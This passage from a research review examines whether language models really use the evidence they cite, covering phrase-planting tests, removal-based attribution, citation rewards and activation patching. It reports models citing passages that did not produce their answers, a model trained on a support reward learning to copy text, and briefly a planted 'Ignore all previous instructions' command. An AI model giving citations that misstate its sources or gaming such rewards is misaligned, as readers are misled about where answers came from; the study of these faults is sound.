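The experiments with random paths come closest to testing whether a model uses the paths it is given. When Luo and colleagues replaced the planned paths in *Reasoning on Graphs* with random ones, F1 on WebQSP fell from 70.81 to 35.24, below the 49.69 it scored with no paths. In the system by Liu and colleagues, random paths lowered Hits@1 from 89.5 to 35.6, while plain Llama 3.1 scored 55.5 without a graph. The supplied paths clearly affect the answers, and irrelevant paths can be worse than none. On CWQ, however, *Reasoning on Graphs* had a higher F1 with random paths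 (37.64) than with no paths (33.76), perhaps because some of the random paths happened to reach the answer.

Even the large drops have two possible explanations. The model may follow the relations from one entity to the next, in which case random relations mislead it. Or it may treat the paths as a list of candidate answers and choose the most familiar one, as it may have done with Busch Stadium. Random paths usually remove the correct answer from that list, so accuracy would fall in both cases. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the end points and changing only the relations, for example by replacing "born in" with "has office in" on the path to France, but none of these studies did this.

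## Experiments that plant words in retrieved passages

The random-path experiments replaced all of a model's evidence at once, but readers of a fact-check usually want to know whether the model wrote a particular sentence using the passage cited beside it. Most research on this question uses question answering, where answers are easy to compare before and after changing the evidence.

Wallat and colleagues consider faithful citations especially important in law and medicine, where documents are hard to check and a model's biases can shape its answers. Some systems produce unfaithful citations by design, because they write the answer first and then search for documents to attach. Others already have the documents in the input when they write the answer and its citations, so their citations may be faithful but aren't guaranteed to be.

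To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues derived a testable condition. If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant material to the input should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

The researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere developed and trained to cite documents. They used questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries that can be answered from Wikipedia. For each question, the model received five passages and produced an answer with citations. The researchers then took a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document, and ran the model again.

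| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it for that phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had considered relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These percentages leave out the 30–37% of cases in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer. For random documents, the phrase reappeared in 936 cases, and the model cited the altered document in 116 of them. Wallat and colleagues concluded that post-rationalization is probably common. But they tested only one model, and they did not measure how often that model would have cited the same documents without the planted phrase.

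### A control without the planted words

Khan and Bhuyan added that control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They told a smaller open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, to answer only from five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from the article about him. A program then appended four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. When the model ran again, it gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the input.

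The program always copied the four consecutive words with the most characters. After the second run, it found the sentence that best matched the original one and checked whether that sentence cited the altered passage. There were three variants:

- **Uncited passage:** the words go into a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite.
- **Unrelated passage:** a passage from another question replaces an uncited one, and the words go into that.
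- **Passage cited elsewhere:** the words go into a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence.

To find the effect of the words themselves, Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the rate without them:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words absent)

Each cell below gives the percentage with the planted words, then the percentage without them. The first three datasets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web pages.

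| Variant | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncited passage | 14.0 / 0 | 9.1 / 0 | 14.8 / 0 | 2.9 / 0 |
| Unrelated passage | 10.8 / 0 | 4.4 / 0 | 8.5 / 0.9 | 2.2 / 0.1 |
| Cited elsewhere, counting a citation anywhere in the answer | 84.1 / 100 | 78.9 / 100 | 82.0 / 100 | 89.6 / 100 |
| Cited elsewhere, counting only the matching sentence | 13.0 / 0 | 13.0 / 0 | 19.7 / 0 | 10.8 / 0.2 |

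For uncited passages, the control must be zero because removing the four planted words restores the original input, and the model's settings make it repeat the original answer, which did not cite that passage. The planted words therefore account for the entire 14.0% on Natural Questions. Across the three Wikipedia datasets, the citation moved for 145 of 1,123 sentences, or about one in eight.

The third row shows why the control matters. The experiment selected these passages because the answer already cited them somewhere, so the rate without planted words is 100%. The raw rates of 79–90% therefore show only that most of these passages kept a citation they already had, which is not evidence of post-rationalization. Subtracting the control gives −10 to −21 points. When the program counted only citations on the matching sentence, the planted words did have an effect, although only RAGTruth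 had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

This artefact doesn't necessarily explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for a similar variant, because they counted citations for the selected phrase. Their rates may be higher partly because Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so it could cite the altered document and keep the original citation, whereas Qwen could give only one. Wallat and colleagues also left out answers in which the phrase didn't reappear, which raises the rate. Khan and Bhuyan kept such answers because the four words reappeared in 60–74% of answers even when nobody had planted them.

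### Agents trained to give correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The training used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the final answer with a reference and rewards a match. If learning to answer correctly also taught a model to cite the passages it used, the agents' citations should have moved less often. The table gives each agent's rate minus the base model's for uncited passages, in percentage points:

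| Agent | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | −1.2 | +4.3 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| ReSearch | +0.1 | −1.6 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| R-Search | +0.7 | +3.1 | +3.8 | +3.0 |

None of the agents clearly improved. The only statistically clear difference is R-Search's three extra points on RAGTruth, where a higher score is worse. This is probably because the rewards did not depend on citations, so an agent was not penalized for citing the wrong passage.

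The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. That is half of the base model's rate on Natural Questions, so training could have removed a quarter of the moved citations there unnoticed. The agents had also learned to run their own searches, but here they received five fixed passages, and they might cite evidence differently when they choose it themselves. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, and the questions it did answer may have been easier to cite.

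### What a moved citation shows

Both planting studies interpret a citation that moves to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization. The supporting passage is still available, and the altered passage has gained only a few words, so a model that cites the source of its answer should still cite the supporting passage. If the citation moves with the planted words, the original citation may also have been a word match that was correct by chance.

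But the planted words also change what the passage says. The cartoon summary already mentioned Batman and the Joker, and after the change it ended with "Heath Ledger plays the", which is part of the answer. Under its instructions, the model could use only the passages and cite only one per sentence, so it could not cite both the summary and the article about Ledger. Citing the summary was a poor choice because the article gives better support, but it may have been an attempt to follow the instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this interpretation but did not check by hand how many of the moved citations it fits.

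Even if the model does match words, another problem is that the answer and the citation can have different causes. Suppose the model took Ledger's name from the article and then chose a citation by looking for matching words. The original citation would be faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, since the article supports the answer and influenced it, but the citation would still move when the words appeared elsewhere. If the model instead answered from parametric knowledge and then carefully picked the passage with the best support, the citation would be unfaithful but would stay in place and pass the test. According to Abbas and colleagues, *How Do LLMs Cite?* found inside one model that shallow heuristics drive citation in parallel with the writing of the answer, which makes such mismatches more likely.

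Wallat and colleagues note a related assumption, that inserting irrelevant text does not change how the model produces its answer. Their test cannot verify this.

The moved citations therefore show how the model selects some of its citations, and they make an unmoved citation weaker evidence of where the answer came from. They don't measure what share of the original citations were unfaithful. A better experiment would vary the meaning of the planted words. For the Acme claim, one version could append "is a city in" to a passage about another town, and another could append "Alder is in France". Only the second adds evidence, so if the model cited the passage equally often in both versions, word matching would be the better explanation. The experiment would also vary the position of the planted words, which always went at the end of the passage.

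Abbas and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by examining the answer instead of the citation. They replaced a value throughout the passages, and the answer kept the original value in 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable cases, depending on the model. In the four larger models, 89–100% of these answers included a citation, about the same share as answers that followed the passages. The researchers had at first left the original value in some passage titles, where the model could read it. Fixing this lowered the share of answers that kept the original value from 18.7% to 8.2% for one model.

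The size of the date change also mattered. With the same model, the rate was 4.6% when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. A model that rejects an impossible date may be showing good judgement, and may still have used the unaltered passage for its original answer. They therefore describe the result as resistance to contradicting evidence, which is only an approximate guide to where the original answer came from.

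### Removing passages

Another kind of test removes text and leaves the rest unchanged. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use this test in *ContextCite* to look for the sources that caused a model to write a statement, whether or not those sources support it. For example, if a model misreads a passage and writes something false, the passage caused the statement but doesn't support it.

ContextCite keeps the model's response fixed and measures how probable it remains without certain sentences in the evidence:

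drop = log p(response | all evidence) − log p(response | evidence without the chosen sentences)

If removing the passage about Alder lowers the probability of the judge's response from 0.8 to 0.2, the log probability drops by log 4, or 1.39. A drop of zero means the removal made no difference.

Removing sentences one at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. If two passages place Alder in France, the response may remain probable when only one is removed, so both appear unimportant. ContextCite instead removes random sets of sentences, often 32 times, and records the probability of the response each time. It then fits a linear model to estimate each sentence's contribution. Because some runs leave out both passages, the linear model can attribute part of the effect to each. The fit needs few runs because usually only a handful of sentences matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough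 for a text of 98 sentences.

With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat alternatives based on attention, similarity of meaning and removing one sentence at a time. When an attacker had hidden a command such as "Ignore all previous instructions" in the evidence, ContextCite ranked the command as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

Later methods need less computation or control for side effects. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) removes each sentence in turn and compares the model's full probability distributions with and without it, which avoids the hundreds of runs that a precise linear fit can require. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) removes a document and measures the per-token drop in the response's probability, keeping the other documents' labels unchanged. Otherwise, removing document 2 would renumber document 3 as 2, which alone could make a response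 that cites "3" less probable.

A passage can make an answer more probable even if the model would have given that answer anyway, so its effect on probability doesn't show where the answer came from. Abbas and colleagues tested whether removal scores could separate answers that kept the old value from answers that followed the edited passages. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, removing single passages scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite, tested on one model, scored 0.51. They suggest that removing a passage reduces support for every possible answer at once, while replacing a value forces the model to choose between two.

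A large drop when a passage is removed should not be presented to readers as proof that the model learned the fact from that passage. ContextCite may still accurately predict what happens when text is removed, which is what it is designed to do. The comparison for ContextCite also included only 35 answers that kept the old value, and keeping the old value is only an approximate sign of where an answer came from.

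### Training models to cite what they use

If rewards for correct answers leave citations unchanged, developers can reward the citations directly. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned removal into a reward. For a statement s with cited sentences E, taken from the full evidence C, the reward is:

reward = log p(s | E) − log p(s | C without E)

The reward for a citation is high when the cited sentences alone make the statement probable and the remaining evidence does not. If those probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1, the reward is ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.95. The system samples ten possible citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. It can also train the model to prefer citations with high rewards.

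Using both steps raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 79.1. GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement, so this score measures citation correctness. The reward is closer to a measure of influence, but it may have the same weakness as the planting test, because a passage that contains the statement's exact words can make the statement more probable whether or not the model originally used that passage. The method also changes only the citations, so an answer that came from parametric knowledge would stay the same and receive a better citation.

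Several newer training methods reward models when evidence supports what they write. *MCite-RL* (2026) adds a citation reward for documents that contain images, and usually improves both accuracy and citation precision. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives search agents extra rewards for intermediate facts that their cited web pages support, but only when the final answer is correct. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) rewards agents when their reasoning agrees with the information they found and their answers agree with that reasoning.

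Rewarding a model for supported sentences can teach it to copy. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to increase the share of its sentences that the passages support. The easiest way to do this was to copy the passages, and the copied share of its text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. Its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and its score for including the correct short answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. A penalty for copying led the model to decline 64.5% of the questions.

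Their solution gives a sentence credit only if it passes three tests:

1. Less than half of its words come from copied runs of five or more words.
2. It says something that the question alone does not establish.
3. The passages support it.

Training then compares individual sentences rather than whole answers, so a copied sentence gains nothing from appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five collections of questions, the median error rate among sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. For one of the models, human annotators found 24.8% of sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. This training makes answers more reliable, but it doesn't train causal use of the passages, because a sentence from parametric knowledge earns full credit if the passages happen to support it.

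*CTRL-RAG* (2026) comes closer to rewarding the use of evidence, because its reward depends on how much the evidence raises the probability of the answer. A model could inflate the reward by repeating the documents, so the reward grows more slowly for long answers. The reward also ignores negative values, which can occur when a document conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge, and those conflicts are among the most important cases for a fact-checker.

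Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test in training, penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. They have not tried it. A model might learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage and otherwise cite as before, so evaluating such training would require a different test.

### Real evidence for real claims

The planting studies use artificial changes, and models may treat real evidence differently. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using a dataset called DRUID. It pairs 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sources with up to five retrieved passages each, for a total of 5,490 pairs. Annotators recorded whether each passage supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient to decide.

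The researchers asked two models whether each claim was true, first without evidence and then with one passage. For each possible answer (true, false or none), let p₀ be its probability without the passage and p₁ its probability with it. They calculated the change as a share of the largest possible change:

Δ = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) if the probability rises, and (p₁ − p₀) / p₀ if it falls

The score for context use averages the three values of Δ, after reversing the sign for answers that conflict with the passage. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and the model's probabilities change as follows:

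| Answer | Without the passage | With the passage | Δ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.57 | +0.57 |
| True | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.60 | +0.60 |
| None | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

The score is 1.67 / 3 = 0.56, on a scale from −1 to 1. A negative score means the passage pushed the model away from what the passage supports.

On two artificial datasets, the models followed supporting evidence much more than refuting evidence, and refuting passages often produced negative scores. On DRUID, negative scores were rare, and the models followed supporting evidence less strongly than the artificial tests had suggested. Conflicts with parametric knowledge were also less common on DRUID. Llama 3.1's answer without evidence conflicted with 97% of the supporting passages in one artificial dataset and 58% of those in DRUID. Half of the retrieved passages in DRUID had no clear stance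 or were insufficient to settle the claim, and the artificial datasets leave out such passages.

Khan and Bhuyan's planting rates were much lower on RAGTruth than on the Wikipedia datasets, which is a reason not to apply the rates directly to fact-checking. Khan and Bhuyan could not tell whether the type of text or the longer answers caused the difference.

Hagström and colleagues also looked for features that predict when a model will use a passage. Length, readability and word overlap with the claim predicted little on DRUID, although overlap had been one of the better predictors for supporting passages in artificial data. Both models were more likely to follow a refuting passage if it came from a fact-checking site, perhaps because such articles discuss the claim directly and in assertive language. These correlations don't establish what caused the models to follow a passage. But if the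 pattern holds, models make the best use of fact-checking articles, which don't yet exist when a claim is new.

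## Experiments that cut or replace facts in the evidence

The planting tests added words that should not have changed the answer. Other experiments remove or replace a fact the answer depends on, so the right answer changes. The training variants of the Acme example likewise removed or altered the triple that places Alder in France. Because the claim stays the same, differences in difficulty between claims can't explain a change in accuracy. If the verdict is still "supported" after the triple is removed, the remaining evidence does not justify it, whatever the model relied on before.

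### Removing words and sentences

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed facts from text evidence in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*. They trained three small language models on each of three datasets, including FEVER, and kept the claims that all three models labelled correctly. A program then removed a sentence from the evidence, or an optional part of one such as a date, an adverb or a subordinate clause, leaving the rest grammatical. One claim was that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence shows only that he revised it.

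Annotators then judged whether the remaining text was enough. In 1,000 cases, all three models had treated the evidence as still sufficient, and the annotators disagreed with them in 430. In another 1,000, all three models had answered "not enough information", and the annotators agreed in 972. The models were therefore reliable when they all said information was missing, but much less so when they all treated the evidence as sufficient. These figures don't measure how often the models miss a gap overall, because the researchers chose equal numbers of cases for the two answers. The models noticed 63% of important missing dates but only 21% of important missing adverbs.

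A newer test removes the sentences that the model itself cites. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, ask a model for a verdict and the sentences behind it, delete those sentences, and ask again, for four rounds. They measure the immediate effect as

sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after the first removal / accuracy before it)

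Accuracy here still means agreement with the original label, so a sensitivity of 100% means that no claim keeps its correct label once the cited sentences are removed. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER.

| Version | Accuracy with all evidence | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 83.08 | 43.79 |
| Ordinary training | 96.18 | 10.75 |
| Training on full and cut evidence | 95.66 | 99.06 |

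Ordinary training produced the most accurate model, but that model's verdicts also depended least on its citations. Deng and colleagues attribute this weak dependence to parametric knowledge. However, they had left out every claim labelled "not enough information", so ordinary training never showed the model a case where abstaining was right, and it may simply have learned to choose between the other two labels.

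In the third version, the model trains on each claim twice, once with all its evidence and once without the sentences that settle it, when it should answer "not enough information". The effect carried over to other subjects. On climate claims, sensitivity was 95.58%, compared with 3.92% after ordinary training. However, accuracy with all the evidence was 74.86%, about 10 points lower than after ordinary training, so the model may also have withheld verdicts that the evidence justified.

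### Judging the evidence as a set

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for question answering if it allows a plausible answer, even one that turns out to be false. For example, a text that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. When Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, applied this definition to 115 difficult examples, its labels matched the human labels on 93% of them.

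Models abstained less often when given retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without text and 18.6% with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 84.1% to 52%. Models also answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient, partly from parametric knowledge and partly by guessing on questions with few possible answers. A system that always declined when the text was insufficient would lose these correct answers, so Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. This raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2–10%. A fact-checker has more reason to decline, because readers can't check a verdict that lacks sufficient evidence, even if it is correct.

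*SURE-RAG* shows why scoring passages separately misses gaps in the evidence. The study built five kinds of examples, 4,026 in total, from 900 groups of questions that need several facts. In the first kind, the evidence is complete. In the next three, a necessary fact is missing, the passages are on the right topic but lack the needed relation, or the passages are unrelated to the question. The fifth kind pairs the original evidence with an altered answer that the evidence contradicts.

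| Method | F1, averaged over the three labels |
|---|---|
| Highest score from any passage | 0.59 |
| Average score of the passages | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.73 |
| One model reads all passages together | 0.89 |
| Combined features of all passage scores | 0.90 |

If the system uses the highest passage score, it tends to answer when one passage looks supportive and another is missing. If it uses the average, neutral passages can outweigh a clear refutation. The study's proposed method, shown in the last row, also accounts for how much the passage scores disagree and how uncertain they are.

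That method relied partly on retrieval scores that came from the way the dataset was built. Without them its F1 fell to 0.84, below the model that reads all passages together but still well above the simple methods. It also did poorly on HaluBench, a collection of natural answers with and without errors, where its F1 for finding unsafe answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. A method that works on deliberately cut evidence therefore may not catch the errors that systems make by themselves.

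### Five versions of one graph

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied the design to knowledge graphs in *GRACE*. They ran the database queries attached to an existing collection of questions on Wikidata to get each answer and the path leading to it. Of 6,046 candidate questions, 4,028 passed their checks. Each of these has five versions of its graph, for a total of 20,140 tests. The question's wording, the four answer options and their order stay the same across the five versions.

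One example asks which currency is used by the country whose capital is Paris.

| Version | What the graph contains | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | A path from Paris to France to the euro | Euro |
| Path cut | Related facts, but one necessary link is missing | Insufficient information |
| Similar entities added | The full path, plus the French franc as a former currency | Euro |
| Highly connected entities added | The full path, plus entities such as Europe and the EU with their many links | Euro |
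| Answer replaced | A path from Paris to France to the French franc | French franc |

A model that learned the currency in training can answer "euro" every time and be right on three of the five versions. If it had learned every answer in the collection and ignored the graphs, it would score 60%. The cut and replaced versions test whether the model uses the graph.

High accuracy on cut graphs means little by itself, because a system can achieve it by abstaining often. One retrieval method that looks for connected facts scored 69.86% on the cut graphs but only 31.33% on the intact ones.

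### Relevance guidance and the sufficiency check

In the main experiment, Pham and colleagues used one language model, Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, without further training. They always gave it the same facts in the same order. They then added two components.

The relevance component treats each triple as a point and connects triples that share an entity. A neural network passes information along these connections, compares each triple with all the others and with the question, and gives each triple a relevance score. The language model reads these scores and the connections alongside the unchanged graph.

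The sufficiency check uses the same network to estimate the probability that the whole graph supports an answer. Both components are trained on pairs of intact and cut graphs. The relevance scores are trained to pick out the facts that a cut removes, and the sufficiency check is trained to rate the intact graph above the cut one. The check is also trained to give a graph a lower rating when it is paired with a question from a different graph, so that looking complete is not enough for a high rating.

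The system then follows this rule:

- if c(q, S) < τ, answer "insufficient information"
- otherwise, answer G(q, O, S, g(q, S))

Here q is the question, S is the graph, O is the list of options, and c(q, S) is the estimated probability that the graph supports an answer. G is the language model and g(q, S) is the relevance guidance. The team chose the threshold τ using 300 separate questions. If τ is 0.6 and c(q, S) is 0.4 for a graph with facts removed, the system abstains, however relevant the individual facts are.

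The table shows accuracy in percent on three of the versions.

| Version | Facts only | With relevance guidance | With guidance and sufficiency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62.76 | 69.02 | 69.02 |
| Similar entities added | 62.14 | 66.63 | 60.10 |
| Path cut | 55.41 | 47.39 | 67.85 |

Relevance guidance helped on all four versions in which the graph still supported an answer, with the largest gain, 7.55 points, when the answer had been replaced. It did harm when the path was cut, because it gave more weight to facts that were still about the right subject but no longer led to an answer. The sufficiency check more than reversed this loss. Across all five versions, the two components together raised accuracy from 57.17% to 62.78% (uncertainty range for the gain, 5.0 to 6.2 points).

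Someone reading a trace can mistake a list of relevant facts for a proof. If a fact-checker highlighted only the two triples about Mira, both would be relevant, but the reader would have to follow them from Acme towards France to notice that the path stops at Alder. A separate sufficiency score would show that something is missing, though a single score for the whole graph does not identify the missing link.

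The sufficiency check can also withhold good answers, as the validation rules did in the audit by Pavlíček and colleagues. Adding similar entities left the full path in the graph, but accuracy fell to about 2 points below the facts-only version. The check did not reliably distinguish an incomplete graph from a complete one that is hard to read.

The check's success is harder to interpret because about 99% of the cut graphs contained an "unknown entity" label, and the check may have learned to look for this label instead of a broken path. Graphs with natural gaps would not usually contain such a label. The evidence that relevance guidance does harm is more secure, since the language model gave more wrong answers on the cut graphs even though it could read the label.

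The experiment also used only one main language model and one source of questions. Every question was multiple choice and included "insufficient information" as an option. A fact-checker with a fixed set of labels works similarly, but a model writing a free explanation isn't reminded that it can abstain.

### Which missing facts matter

In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of removing different parts of a graph. They tested 13 systems on 1,050 questions, removing up to about 30% of the facts supplied for each question. Removing facts close to the answer lowered every system's F1 score, by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing facts close to the entity named in the question usually had little effect, though one system improved by 24.1 points, perhaps because it had fewer distractions.

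Unlike GRACE's scoring, that of Wang and colleagues always counts the original answer as correct, even if the remaining graph no longer supports it. This penalizes a system that rightly abstains and makes one that falls back on parametric knowledge look robust. A fact-checker described as "robust to missing evidence" may therefore be ignoring the fact that evidence is missing.

Some systems try to make up for missing facts. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) predicts them from patterns in the rest of the graph. It kept its advantage over comparable methods with several language models, which suggests that a stronger model alone does not solve the problem. The system in *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) checks whether the graph is sufficient and goes back to the source text if it isn't. Its scores barely changed as the researchers damaged more of the graph. Recovered text has an advantage for fact-checking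 because a reader can open the passage, while the trace should label predicted triples as guesses.

### When the evidence contradicts the model

Replacing the answer creates a conflict between the supplied graph and the model's parametric knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes this conflict from conflicts between retrieved passages and from contradictions within the model's own knowledge. In GRACE, even systems that always read the graph handled the conflict poorly, and skipping the graph made performance worse. Pham and colleagues tested a classifier that decided whether retrieval was necessary using only the question, which doesn't show that the graph contains a different answer. The classifier avoided 68% of retrievals, but accuracy on graphs with replaced answers fell from 42.38% to 32.72%.

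"French franc" is the right response in GRACE because the test measures agreement with the graph. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, reward the opposite behaviour when the evidence is false. They asked seven models to judge real claims several times without evidence. If a model was right, they gave it false evidence and measured how often it kept its verdict, the persistence rate. If it was wrong, they gave it accurate evidence and measured how often it changed its mind, the correction rate. They then calculated

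margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

A positive margin means that accurate evidence corrects the model more often than false evidence misleads it. The table covers claims on which the model always gave the same verdict when it had no evidence.

| Model | Persistence | Correction | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 71.70% | 40.75% | +0.12 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 29.95% | 30.80% | −0.39 |

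Accuracy without evidence was a poor predictor of accuracy with false evidence. Qwen3-32B judged 87.72% of the claims correctly from parametric knowledge, but 44.70% when given false evidence.

A model that sticks to "euro" fails the GRACE test, while Sun and colleagues count it as a success when a model sticks to a true verdict despite false evidence. The right behaviour for a fact-checker depends on what its verdict means. If "supported" describes how the claim relates to the evidence, the model should follow the evidence, and someone should check the sources separately. A reader who wants to know whether the claim is true would also benefit from a warning when the model gives a different verdict without the evidence.

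Sun and colleagues instead have the system judge the claim five times with evidence and five times without. The system uses parametric knowledge if the verdicts without evidence are sufficiently more stable. With Llama 3, this raised accuracy, averaged over true and false evidence, to 62.10%, compared with 58.05% for the best alternative. But when the system uses parametric knowledge, the verdict is not based on the passages in the trace, so readers would need to know which source it used.

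### Confidence when the model doubts its evidence

A system can also report how confident it is. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. In *When to Trust*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) try to improve calibration for answers based on graph paths. The model answers once, then again after a prompt tells it to assume it was wrong because the paths were poor. A third prompt tells it to assume it misused the paths. The paths stay the same throughout.

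Another prompt then compares the three answers. The published formula rewards answers that are probable and whose probability stays stable across the prompts:

score = average probability × (1 − difference between highest and lowest probability)

However, the prompt instructs the model to set each answer's probability in all three cases to the share of the three answers that match it. The difference is then zero, and the score equals that share. If two of the three answers agree, their score is about 0.67.

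With GPT-3.5 on one-step questions about films, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.433 to 0.067. Much of this improvement came from accuracy rising from 55.4% to 87.6%. Without the two challenging prompts, accuracy was already 86.5%. The gap was then 0.134, almost exactly what a system would get by reporting full confidence in every answer, and adding the prompts halved it.

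The three answers may agree even if the paths do not support them. A model that learned in training that France uses the euro may answer "euro" to every prompt, even if the path stops at France. To find out whether the model's confidence depends on the evidence, researchers would have to cut the path and see whether the confidence falls.

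## Measurements inside the model

In the experiments so far, researchers change the evidence and observe what the model writes. This shows how the model responds to the new input, but not directly how it produced the original answer. A citation can look the same whether the model read the fact or recalled it, so van Dort and Heuss argue in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that researchers have to examine the computation inside the model.

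Abbas and colleagues tested whether an automatic check of the output could instead show whether an answer followed the passage. They checked the answers from their edited passages with an entailment model, which estimates whether a text supports a statement. For all six language models, its scores distinguished answers that kept the old value from answers that followed the passages no better than chance. This was partly because the checker was weak, since a careful reader would have noticed that the edited passages contradicted the old values. But a better checker would not help when the passage agrees with the language model's parametric knowledge.

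### Copying activations between two runs

Each layer of a language model updates a list of numbers for every token, using two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's numbers separately and appear to store much of the model's parametric knowledge. The numbers a component produces are its activations.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. To study citations, researchers can proceed as follows:

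1. Ask for the capital of Uganda, supply the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and save the activations.
2. Ask the same question with an irrelevant document.
3. Repeat the run with the irrelevant document, but overwrite one activation with the value saved in step 1.
4. Measure how far the tendency to cite returns.

After the answer, the model can open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. It gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. The logit of the bracket minus the logit of the full stop measures the tendency to cite. Van Dort and Heuss normalise the result:

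score = (patched difference − irrelevant difference) / (relevant difference − irrelevant difference)

If the difference is 3 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one, and −0.5 after the patch, the score is (−0.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.3. This means the copied activation restored 30% of the tendency to cite.

Researchers can also copy activations in the other direction, from the irrelevant run into the relevant one, to see what stops the citation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the two directions can give different results. If the model needs two active components to cite, disrupting either one stops the citation, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the citation back, but disrupting only one has no effect.

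### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They gave it short single-fact questions from the PopQA dataset, each with one document that either contained the answer or stated an unrelated fact in a similar form. The prompt told the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. For the patching, they used only questions built on one sentence template, where the model clearly favoured a citation in one run and a full stop in the other.

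The citations depended on more than one component. In the first layer, an MLP processes "Uganda" where it appears in the document, and later components pass the result to the same word in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet changing the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. That activation therefore seems to encode that the document mentioned the same entity.

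Many attention heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 then contribute. Restoring one attention head typically recovered 10 to 30% of the tendency to cite, while corrupting one particular head removed more than 60%, measured by the normalised score rather than the number of citations. In the invented example, a 60% loss would lower the difference from 3 to 0, making a citation and a full stop equally likely. Later components raise the bracket's logit relative to the full stop's, but the measure cannot show whether they promote citing or discourage ending the sentence.

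The results fit a mechanism that needs several conditions at once, since it was easy to disrupt and hard to trigger. To test whether they had found the right components, van Dort and Heuss made the components' outputs stronger or weaker:

| Test | Change to the outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing citations, PopQA | Multiplied by 1.2 | Over 90% restored, with almost no effect on the answers |
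| Spurious citations, PopQA | Multiplied by 0.6 | 9 of 13 suppressed, with slightly fewer correct answers |
| Questions with several documents, HotpotQA | Multiplied by 1.2 | Share citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.001 to 0.024 |

When van Dort and Heuss strengthened these components across all the PopQA questions, correct and spurious citations both increased, and weakening them reduced both. The intervention therefore works more like a general control on how readily the model cites than a way to make it cite what it used. Strengthening the components could add a citation to an answer that came from parametric knowledge.

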